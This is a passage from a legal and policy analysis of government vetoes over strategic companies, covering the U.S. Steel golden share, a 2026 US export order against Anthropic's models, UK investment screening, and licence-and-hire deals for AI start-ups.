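U.S. Steel and Nippon made a due process claim against Biden, arguing that he had decided to block the sale before CFIUS investigated it. They made no such claim against Trump, who gave them the deal they wanted.

### Whether consent makes the share lawful

The Harvard Law Review argues that the share is legally sound and that the government can obtain one only if the company agrees. Consent helps the government's legal position because a company that signed an agreement and took the benefit would struggle to persuade a court that it had been forced. Nippon could also have abandoned the deal, leaving U.S. Steel independent.

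But much of the arrangement's legal basis came from the statute, which authorised the conditions and let the government forbid the sale, giving Nippon a reason to agree. Consent also does not make every condition lawful, because under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions a government may not make a benefit conditional on the recipient giving up a constitutional right. The Harvard article finds no such right at stake in the conditions on steel plants, investment budgets and trade actions.

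Nippon's full ownership of U.S. Steel after the takeover also made consent easier. The former shareholders had received cash, so no minority investors remained who could complain that the vetoes had lowered the value of their stock. An AI developer that issued a special share would still have such investors.

### The argument over its usefulness

The Harvard Law Review argues that, as policy, a golden share has two advantages over an ordinary national security agreement. First, it makes the government something like a principal and the company its agent, so the company must put the national interest ahead of its own when they conflict. Second, it is more flexible. An ordinary agreement usually sets fixed limits, whereas a company subject to a veto can still argue for a particular plant closure.

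The agency comparison goes too far. The vetoes require U.S. Steel to seek the government's consent on the listed matters, but it can pursue Nippon's interests on everything else. Flexibility is a better argument for a golden share, especially one meant to last for decades, though it also gives the holder more room to bargain. The article recommends golden shares only for acquisitions of moderate risk. If the risk is severe, continued government involvement may not fix it, and if the risk is slight, the prospect of that involvement may drive the buyer away.

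Critics doubt that national security was ever the reason for the government's intervention. Techdirt quotes the trade analyst Scott Lincicome, who wrote that the American military needs very little domestic steel and gets none of it from U.S. Steel. The charter gives this criticism some support. Its price floor protects rival steelmakers from being undercut, and its ban on salary cuts protects workers. Both may be reasonable industrial policy, but neither has much to do with the risk that a Japanese owner poses to national security. The Harvard article argues in response that many of the terms resemble those in earlier CFIUS agreements, and that presidents have wide latitude to decide what counts as a threat. That is a good defence in court, but critics are worried by the same latitude.

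Techdirt also objects that the charter gives power to one named politician, while ordinary foreign investment reviews give it to agencies that have expertise and outlast a president. This objection is strong and would apply to any company. Giving the consent right to an office instead would resolve it without weakening any veto. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, made a broader point to S&P Global: "It is not normal for the government to get shares in companies it reviews".

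### An AI developer without a foreign buyer

The government could not use Section 721 to obtain a share in an American developer that is not being sold to a foreign buyer. Without a transaction to review, CFIUS has nothing to prohibit and so cannot offer approval in exchange for a share. The government would have to get its vetoes another way.

Congress could require developers above some threshold to issue a special share. This is the most secure route, since the law could name the holder, list the triggers and provide for appeals. It would also apply to developers that refuse to bargain, and they could then bring takings claims.

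Bargaining for the share would be quicker. In return, the government could offer a contract, a loan, access to federal land for data centres or clearance for a merger. It would need legal authority for each of these and for holding the share, and it would lose section 721's protection from judicial review. The doctrine of unconstitutional conditions would also matter more than it did for steel. If courts treated publishing a model or its output as protected speech, a developer could argue that the government had used the bargain to gain a power of censorship it could not have imposed.

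The government could also wait for a foreign investor. If an overseas company or state fund made a large purchase of a kind the law covers, CFIUS might be able to impose conditions on it. Those conditions would have to address the concerns posed by that purchase. A veto over giving the investor a copy of the model weights would plainly qualify. A veto over releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be harder to justify, since the danger would exist whoever owned the company. The steel price floor suggests that a determined president could impose conditions only loosely connected to the purchase. The developer could keep vetoes out of its charter by turning down the investment. Nippon had no such easy alternative, because it wanted the whole company.

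Enforcement would also differ. If U.S. Steel breaks the national security agreement, the June order again prohibits Nippon's ownership, and CFIUS has its own remedies for violations. The Harvard Law Review notes that the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman still considers the government's enforcement options relatively weak. They would be even weaker against an AI developer with no foreign owner, because there would be no acquisition to undo. A government that bargains for its share should therefore be able to revoke what it gives in return, for example by making a contract or loan conditional on compliance.

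### The steel terms in an AI charter

Some of the steel terms would suit a frontier developer with little change. Others have no useful counterpart.

| U.S. Steel needs consent to | Closest equivalent for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Amend its charter | The same clause |
| Change its name, headquarters or legal seat | The same clause without the name, extended to the main research operations |
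| Cut or delay the $11 billion investment | Cutting a scheduled budget for security, testing or American computing capacity |
| Close, idle or sell plants | Selling or closing a research division or a data centre it owns; no equivalent for rented machines |
| Disregard recommendations on trade actions | Releasing a model against a testing agency's recommendation |
| Buy American competitors | Buying a rival developer, or licensing its technology and hiring its staff |
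| Sell below 85% of an index price | None that would serve security |
| Take Japanese government aid | Taking money from a foreign state or its investment fund |
| Cut base salaries | None; a developer loses researchers when rivals offer more |
| Change its sourcing of materials | Moving to foreign suppliers of chips or computing power |
| Move production or jobs abroad (announced, but not in the June charter's list) | Training models, hosting weights or moving research teams abroad |

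The trade clause may be the most useful precedent for an AI charter. It leaves named agencies to judge what makes a good trade action, and the company must follow their recommendation unless it gets consent to do otherwise. An AI charter could treat a testing agency's advice in the same way, so that the developer would need consent only to release a model against that advice.

The U.S. Steel share offers no precedent for a veto over copying a company's main asset. U.S. Steel would lose its Granite City plant in Illinois if it moved the plant abroad, but a developer can send a copy of a model's weights abroad and keep the original. The slab plan was also public about two months before the work was due to stop, and hundreds of workers had strong reason to raise the alarm. A transfer of weights may take hours, and perhaps only a few engineers would know about it. A clause modelled on the plant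 veto would therefore need to require notice before any transfer, let the holder inspect access logs, and require technical controls that block the copy until the holder consents.

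## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. This law restricts what people may send abroad or reveal to foreigners. The government owned no shares in the company and had no foreign purchase to review. The controls lasted eighteen days.

### From the letter to the withdrawal

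Anthropic had launched the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic intended it for government bodies and selected companies. Fable 5, the public version, ran on the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing its hacking abilities (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

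Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors and suppliers, then reported a way around some of those safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an essay for the legal website Lawfare, gives both sides' accounts of what followed. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort. Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company did not deny that a bypass existed, but it disputed that this justified recalling a widely used product.

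At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an is-informed letter, a notice from the Commerce Department that a named company needs an export licence for a named item. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

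More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On June 18, four members of Congress asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had held other developers' models to the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

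Lutnick eased the order on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The order still covered Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The Trump administration withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day, with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks and, for a time, sent some ordinary coding work to an older model. Although the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration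 lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

Anthropic also agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with officials on how it releases current and later models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The holder of a special share could bargain in the same way.

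### What the law counts as an export

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies that act through a long set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations. The letter to Anthropic covered four kinds of transaction:

- Export: sending or taking an item out of the United States.
- Re-export: sending the item from one foreign country to another.
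- In-country transfer: passing the item on within a single foreign country.
- Deemed export: releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world.

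Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That risk is a weak reason to cut off a law firm in Toronto. The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

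### Weights and prompts

Model weights fit the four terms well. An engineer who copies the weights to a server in Singapore sends an item out of the country, and one who gives the file to a foreign colleague in California releases technology. In either case, whoever receives the weights could then run the model without Anthropic. A customer in Toronto who types a question gets only an answer, and the weights do not move.

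Rozenshtein thinks the government's authority was at least plausible, but finds some uses of it much easier to defend than others. A control on the weights would be the easiest to defend, but it would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would mainly shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the flaw. Commerce could also argue for controlling particular answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's instructions for building an attack tool might qualify. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

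*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a post on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a release, and BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item or potential access to it does not necessarily count as one. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. As for controlling the models' answers, Lutnick's letter named the models but did not identify any particular outputs or any controlled items those outputs would help to build.

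Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The blog post compares distillation with reverse engineering. Customers receive software as object code, the version a computer runs, and a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. But the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so the chance of extracting something valuable is not enough to count as a release.

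The comparison helps Anthropic but isn't decisive. Regulators expressly excluded object code and have not done the same for model access, and Anthropic itself says distillation is already happening. However, distillation requires an enormous number of queries, so Commerce could have addressed it by restricting heavy users.

Past practice counts against Commerce too. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred, and they were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

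Emergency sanctions law might not have been a better legal basis for the order. The Treasury already uses it to ban the supply of some cloud services to Russia, but the statute bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify as such.

Commerce therefore had a good case for controlling the weights but a poor one for cutting off ordinary customers. The weakness of the second case was little help to Anthropic in June, because ignoring an export order risks criminal and civil penalties. Switching the models off was much safer than testing the government's reading of the law.

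### The rule on model weights

Commerce had already written a rule covering model weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Besides controls on chips, the rule added entry 4E091 to the export control list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). A developer would have needed authorisation to send such weights abroad, but the entry did not stop it from publishing them for anyone to download.

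Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. The weights entry was therefore still formally in force when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although the Harvard blog post describes the rule as already rescinded.

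Commerce formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and deleted the weights entry, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the old one "has never been enforced". The new rule focuses on computing power. For example, it requires a licence to export advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

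The control list no longer has an entry written for model weights. Commerce can still try to block a particular transfer with an is-informed letter, and general rules, such as those on military intelligence users, may apply to some recipients. But a developer planning to host its weights in a friendly country may have no duty to tell the government first, and Commerce can't stop a transfer it doesn't know about. A special share that required notice and consent would close much of that gap for the company that issued it, and a public licensing rule could close it for every developer. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category of the control list to set a common technical threshold.

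### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, but at first gave only a small group of partners access. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had done this at the government's request and had told the government who the partners were. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI described the process as sharing names and getting feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer.

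No law required OpenAI to wait. The voluntary review that Trump had ordered on June 2 gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the order rules out reading it as permission for mandatory licensing or advance approval.

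But Tom's Hardware noted that Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without prior approval, and OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening. In July Kessler made the threat explicit, telling the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they skipped the voluntary route. A request backed by that threat works much like a veto, although the government has no formal power to refuse consent.

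OpenAI could still set some terms. It called the limited release a short-term step, said such a process should not become the long-term default, and promised general availability within weeks. In return, it hoped to help shape a "repeatable process" for later models. A company facing a formal veto might have to wait until the veto holder was satisfied.

An informal veto is also harder to see and to contest. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The White House said it had finished its voluntary framework in August, but showed the details only to the companies involved. On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for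 AI model release*). The consent terms of a special share would at least be in a public charter, as they are at U.S. Steel.

### Export controls and ownership vetoes compared

An export control can take effect within hours and applies to models already in use. The June letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments, and Anthropic complied the same evening. A special share works best before a release, because the company must wait for consent and the holder can prevent a launch by doing nothing. An ordinary veto does little after a launch. The holder of a share in Anthropic could have refused consent to Fable 5 on June 8, but could have recalled the model on June 12 only if the charter made consent temporary or let the holder withdraw it.

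Export law carries criminal penalties that may deter an employee from copying the weights, and it still applies to an item after it leaves the company that made it. A licensed customer in Germany, for example, would need permission to re-export controlled weights to Brazil. A special share binds only the company that issued it, so its holder would have to make the developer restrict onward transfers in its contract with the German customer. However, export law applies only when there is a foreign recipient. An American developer could sell its weights to an American company with worse security without exporting anything. A charter clause could require consent for that sale as well. It could also let foreign researchers keep working on the model, which Lutnick's first letter did not.

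The June order did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked nationality could keep serving Americans under a similar order, but an American criminal could then go on exploiting the same weakness. A deployment veto avoids this problem because it can cover release to anyone. But this also gives the holder direct power over what Americans may use, and it would probably draw stronger free speech objections than a rule about foreigners.

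No court has decided whether the June order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Governments can often avoid a ruling by ending a restriction before a court decides. In an older dispute over arms exports, the D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal as moot because the State Department had ended its policy of refusing the exporter's licences. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary statute for challenging federal agencies, so challengers are largely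 limited to arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

A dispute over a special share would start with the charter's wording. Delaware's judges regularly decide whether a merger or conversion falls within a consent clause, and they could do the same for a release or a transfer of weights. They would find it harder to judge whether the holder had a good reason to refuse, unless the charter listed the permitted grounds. Even a quick ruling might come too late for a developer. The Trade Desk case took about a month, almost twice as long as the June controls.

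The tools differ most when a company changes hands or moves. A foreign buyer can acquire a developer's stock without moving any weights, so the purchase would not in itself be an export. CFIUS, or the holder of a special share with a veto over changes of control, would have to deal with it. Export law would matter later, if the new owner wanted to send the weights to its own country or give its own engineers access to them. If the developer instead sold its weights to another American company, an entry on the control list would bind the buyer as well. An is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, so Commerce would have to write to the buyer too. A special share in the developer would not give its holder control over the weights after the sale, so the holder would want a veto over the sale itself.

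A developer that moved its headquarters abroad might need a licence to take its existing weights, but its researchers could leave and train a new model elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* covered some weights produced outside the United States, but that provision depended on the entry that Commerce deleted in November. The remaining chip controls apply according to where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. They would still hurt a developer that moved to China or acquired a Chinese parent, but would do much less to discourage a move to Britain. The holder of a special share could veto that move.

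## British orders and takeover undertakings for technology firms

The British government can block or reverse the purchase of a technology company without owning any of it. The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets ministers review deals that might threaten national security, whatever the buyer's nationality. Unlike section 721 in the United States, the Act also covers purchases of a technology alone. Before these powers took effect in January 2022, ministers had narrower merger rules and sometimes settled for an undertaking, a binding promise from a buyer or company to a government or takeover regulator.

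### Control of a company and control of an asset

Under the Act, a buyer gains control of a company when its holding of shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50% or reaches 75%. It also gains control if it acquires enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution, or if its rights let it "materially" influence the company's policy. The Act sets no minimum percentage for material influence, so an investor with 10% and strong consent rights might qualify.

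The Act covers foreign companies that do business in Britain or supply goods or services there, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both expanded in the country (Koopman, 2026, *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes*). The British government might therefore be able to review a US government special share in either company, because a veto over sales and model releases would arguably give Washington material influence over the company's policy. Senator Sanders's bill would give the US Treasury half of all stock, which would cross the 25% threshold outright. A British minister would be unlikely to fight the US government over this, but the company's lawyers would have to consider whether to notify the British government.

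Assets include land, physical goods and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value. The Act gives trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software as examples. It doesn't mention model weights, but they are plainly information with commercial value. Someone gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how others use it. This definition is broad enough to cover ordinary consumer purchases, so the UK Parliament exempted most acquisitions that individuals make outside their trade or business.

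The Act still applies only when somebody acquires a right. If a developer copies its weights to its own data centre in another country, or moves its main laboratory there, the Act probably doesn't apply because nobody else has gained control. The Act is also poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous release. A business that subscribes to a model may technically gain a right to use software, but a minister would then be reviewing customers' purchases, although the danger came from the developer's decision to launch.

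### Notification, deadlines and orders

Buyers must notify the government before completing certain deals in listed sectors, which include AI. The duty applies when a buyer crosses a share or voting threshold or gains enough votes to pass or block a resolution. It doesn't apply when a buyer gains only material influence or, so far, when it buys assets, though ministers could extend it to assets by regulation. A deal completed without the required approval is void, like an act without consent under U.S. Steel's charter, unless a minister validates it afterwards. Completing such a deal is also a crime, and a business can be fined up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

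After a consultation that closed in October 2025, the UK government decided to change several sector definitions, including narrowing the one for AI, so that fewer low-risk deals need notification. The new AI definition will exclude "off-the-shelf" tools, according to the law firm Bristows' *Changes announced to the UK FDI mandatory notification regime*. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, from the defence think tank RUSI, notes that the changes still needed secondary legislation in late September 2026. A company that trains its own frontier models should still fall within the AI category.

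Once a minister accepts a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. Ministers can also call in a deal that nobody notified, within six months of learning of it and no later than five years after it happened. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer had a duty to notify. Ministers can call in each deal only once, so a buyer can generally rely on clearance.

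A review can end in a final order, which may set conditions on a deal, prohibit it or unwind it if it has already closed. The order's terms must be "necessary and proportionate" to the security risk. A Cabinet Office minister makes the decision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024). The government must publish a notice of every final order but need not publish anything about a deal before then, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). A review may therefore never become public if the buyer withdraws before it ends.

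Ministers rarely make final orders under the National Security and Investment (NSI) Act. In the year to March 2026, the government received 1,324 notifications, of which 147 were voluntary, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). Bristows reports that it reviewed 1,220 and called in 54 of them, plus six deals that officials had found by monitoring the market. Ministers made nine final orders that year. Only one prohibited a deal, a Chinese-backed buyer's proposed acquisition of assets from the British company Versarien.

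According to RUSI, 52% of the year's call-ins involved buyers with British links, 30% involved Chinese ones and 23% American ones (a buyer can count under more than one country). The high British figure matters for AI because a domestic buyer with poor security can also be a danger. Conditions can also require action. In 2025 ministers cleared the purchase of Oxford Nanoscience on condition that the company kept manufacturing in and supplying from the UK. The vetoes over plant closures at U.S. Steel have a similar effect.

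### A licence from the University of Manchester

Ministers have used the asset power to stop a university from licensing a design. Researchers at the University of Manchester had developed two image sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, that process images within the sensor. Such a sensor can send out detected movement instead of a raw image, which makes a camera fast and saves electricity, according to the university's *SCAMP Vision Sensor*. This could be useful in a household robot and presumably also in a military drone.

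The University of Manchester had agreed to let Beijing Infinite Vision Technology use robot vision designs to develop, manufacture and sell products. On July 20, 2022 the business secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, blocked the deal (UKTN, *UK blocks University of Manchester robot vision deal with Chinese firm*, 2022). In *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), BEIS, then the business department, treated the grant of the licence as a gain of control over an asset. It said that the technology had civilian and military uses and could help build defence capabilities that might endanger Britain.

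No shares changed hands, and the university would have kept its designs. The order is therefore a close precedent for blocking a licence of model weights. A minister could make a similar order if a British developer agreed to give its weights to a foreign company, whether or not that company wanted to invest. The government still applies the power to universities' technology. In August 2026 it published a decision on a purchase of chipmaking patents and know-how from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office, *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how*, 2026).

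A minister can act on a licence only after learning of it. Nobody has to notify the government of an asset deal, so it depends on voluntary notices and its own monitoring. That may be good enough for a sensor, because a licensee needs time to turn the design into a product, and an order that comes a few weeks late can still prevent much of the harm. But the recipient of model weights could be running the model the same day. Britain could partly close this gap without a special share by requiring notification of transfers of model weights. That requirement would cover only transfers to someone else, while a special share could also cover a developer copying weights to its own machines abroad.

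### The forced sale of Newport Wafer Fab

On July 5, 2021, Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, bought the 86% it didn't already own of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in South Wales. The Act's review powers had not yet taken effect, but they cover deals completed on or after November 12, 2020.

On November 16, 2022, more than sixteen months after the purchase, the government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company. It was the first time ministers had used the Act to undo a completed corporate takeover, according to Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022).

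BEIS's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) mostly cites future risks. The site might return to making compound semiconductors, chips built from more than one element, and the resulting know-how could undermine British capabilities. Nexperia might also learn from the other chip firms around the factory in South Wales, and its presence might keep them out of future projects relevant to national security.

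Nexperia (2022) said it was shocked, since two earlier security reviews had cleared the purchase, and it rejected the security concerns. Its complaint about the reversal is partly fair, because a buyer that has passed two reviews and run a factory for more than a year has reason to think the matter is closed. But the deal fell in a gap between the old rules and the new Act. Today a buyer in a listed sector would need approval before completing the purchase, so the same complaint would be harder to make.

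A forced sale can transfer a factory to new owners, but the previous owner keeps what it learned there. This problem would be far worse with an AI company. A buyer that had owned a frontier developer for sixteen months could have copied every set of weights and read all the training code, and it would still have the copies and the knowledge after selling its shares. The government would therefore need to decide on the acquisition before the buyer got access.

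A special share in Newport Wafer Fab would have given ministers a veto in July 2021 without a retrospective law, but it is less clear whether they would have used it. If the earlier reviews had satisfied them, they would presumably have consented. They could not then have used the share to take back the 86% stake if they changed their minds.

### Arm and the promise on jobs

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that other companies make or build into their own chips. When the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought it in 2016, the government could have examined the deal under the older merger rules. SoftBank avoided a review partly because it had made a legally binding commitment on jobs, according to Fortune (2020).

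An undertaking like this can oblige a buyer to hire people or keep an office open, and officials can easily check compliance by counting staff. But it covers only what the negotiators thought of, and it usually lasts for a fixed number of years, after which the buyer can do as it likes. U.S. Steel's charter has a similar weakness where its vetoes expire on set dates, as with the Granite City plant.

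SoftBank's promise also gave Britain little say over who owned Arm next. In September 2020 the American chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said talks with the British government had only just begun and there was plenty of time to agree commitments on investment or jobs. Four years after SoftBank's promise, ministers were bargaining again with a new buyer. Nvidia gave up the purchase in 2022. A special share with a veto over changes of control would have given the government the same right to refuse Nvidia that it had with SoftBank.

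Even with a special share, the British government might well have consented to SoftBank's purchase of Arm. It accepted a promise on jobs in place of a review, so it was not looking for a reason to block the sale. Later ministers with different worries could still use a permanent veto at the next sale, but a buyer will pay less for a company that it may not be free to resell.

Arm later listed its shares in New York. Koopman calls Arm the most prominent example of a British company that grew large elsewhere, and puts its value at around $370 billion. The 2021 Act does little about such listings, because a company can sell shares to thousands of investors without any of them crossing the 25% threshold. A special share with a relocation veto would not stop a foreign listing either, unless the veto also covered the choice of stock exchange.

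Peter Kyle, as business secretary, argued for a different remedy in June 2026, telling The Sunday Times that the government would take more risks with public money. Koopman reports that it was preparing to buy larger stakes in fast-growing companies. In July Kyle told MPs that too many British firms move to America or elsewhere once they are worth a billion dollars, because of the capital available there and the regulatory environment. The stakes would "scale it in order to keep it here", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *The work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2026).

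If Kyle is right about the cause, a veto alone would do little good. It could stop a company from leaving but would not give it the money it had hoped to find abroad. Public investment would give the government something to offer in exchange for a special share. A young company that needs cash may accept a short list of vetoes in return, but an established one with eager investors has little reason to. The government therefore has the best chance of getting a special share early, when officials know least about which companies will matter.

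### DeepMind under today's law

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The older merger rules let ministers intervene over national security, financial stability and media ownership, but whether the rules applied depended mostly on the size of the business being sold, and DeepMind had hardly any sales. Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, asked in a 2018 essay whether the government should have blocked the deal.

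If the National Security and Investment Act 2021 had been in force when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the government could at least have reviewed the purchase. Google was buying the whole company, so it would have crossed every share threshold. If DeepMind's research met the definition of AI in the regulations, Google would have had to notify the government and wait for approval, and a purchase without approval would have been void. Ministers could have blocked the sale or attached conditions, such as keeping the main laboratory in London.

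If ministers had held today's investment screening powers in 2014, they would probably have allowed Google to buy DeepMind. The government cleared 95.6% of the notifications it reviewed in the latest year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026), and the year's only prohibition concerned a Chinese-backed buyer. Google was American, and DeepMind was best known for software that taught itself to play old video games. A minister would have had to show a risk to national security, and it is hard to argue that a company poses one because it may be among the most important in the world in ten years. Conditions on research and staff seem more plausible than a refusal.

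A special share could have let the government refuse the takeover on broader grounds, such as keeping an important research group under British control, if its terms named them. Refusal would have had drawbacks, since DeepMind needed a great deal of money and computing power, and Google had both. DeepMind's researchers could also have resigned and joined Google anyway, perhaps with a licence to the laboratory's technology, which is now a familiar way to avoid a takeover. Nobody can say whether an independent DeepMind would have become a British frontier developer or run out of funds.

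The share would have made a bigger difference after the sale. Once ministers had cleared Google's purchase, the Act would have given them little say over what Google did with DeepMind, apart from enforcing any conditions. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own research group, Google Brain. A special share that survived the takeover could have required the government's consent before DeepMind moved its main research abroad or gave its model weights to its parent. Google could still have trained its next model in California, in a company that the share did not bind, and moved the work there project by project. To prevent that, the terms would have had to cover transfers of staff and research programmes within the group, and those terms might have deterred Google from buying DeepMind.

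Britain probably could not have got such a share in 2014, because DeepMind was privately owned and the state had nothing to offer it. The 2021 Act now gives ministers some leverage, because a buyer that needs clearance has a reason to accept conditions. Ministers could perhaps make a special share one of those conditions, as the Americans did with Nippon Steel, if they could show that it was necessary and proportionate to the risk from that buyer.

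## Deals that move an AI company's staff and technology without a takeover

If Britain had held a special share in DeepMind in 2014, a veto over "the acquisition of a majority of the company's shares" would have covered the sale to Google. But it would have missed several of the largest deals for AI start-ups since 2024. These were licence-and-hire deals, in which a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Senator Warren's office (2026) calls this "reverse acquihiring" and describes it as a way to acquire control of a company's key assets.

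### What Microsoft got from Inflection

Inflection, founded in 2022, trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and almost all its team. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds*.

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) leaves out the sums but describes four agreements that came with the job offers:

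- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property;
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment and gave up any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection;
- a promise that some of the departing staff would give Inflection technical support for a transition period.

Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters. Inflection kept Pi and its intellectual property, appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. In August it announced a cap on free use of Pi to save computing power.

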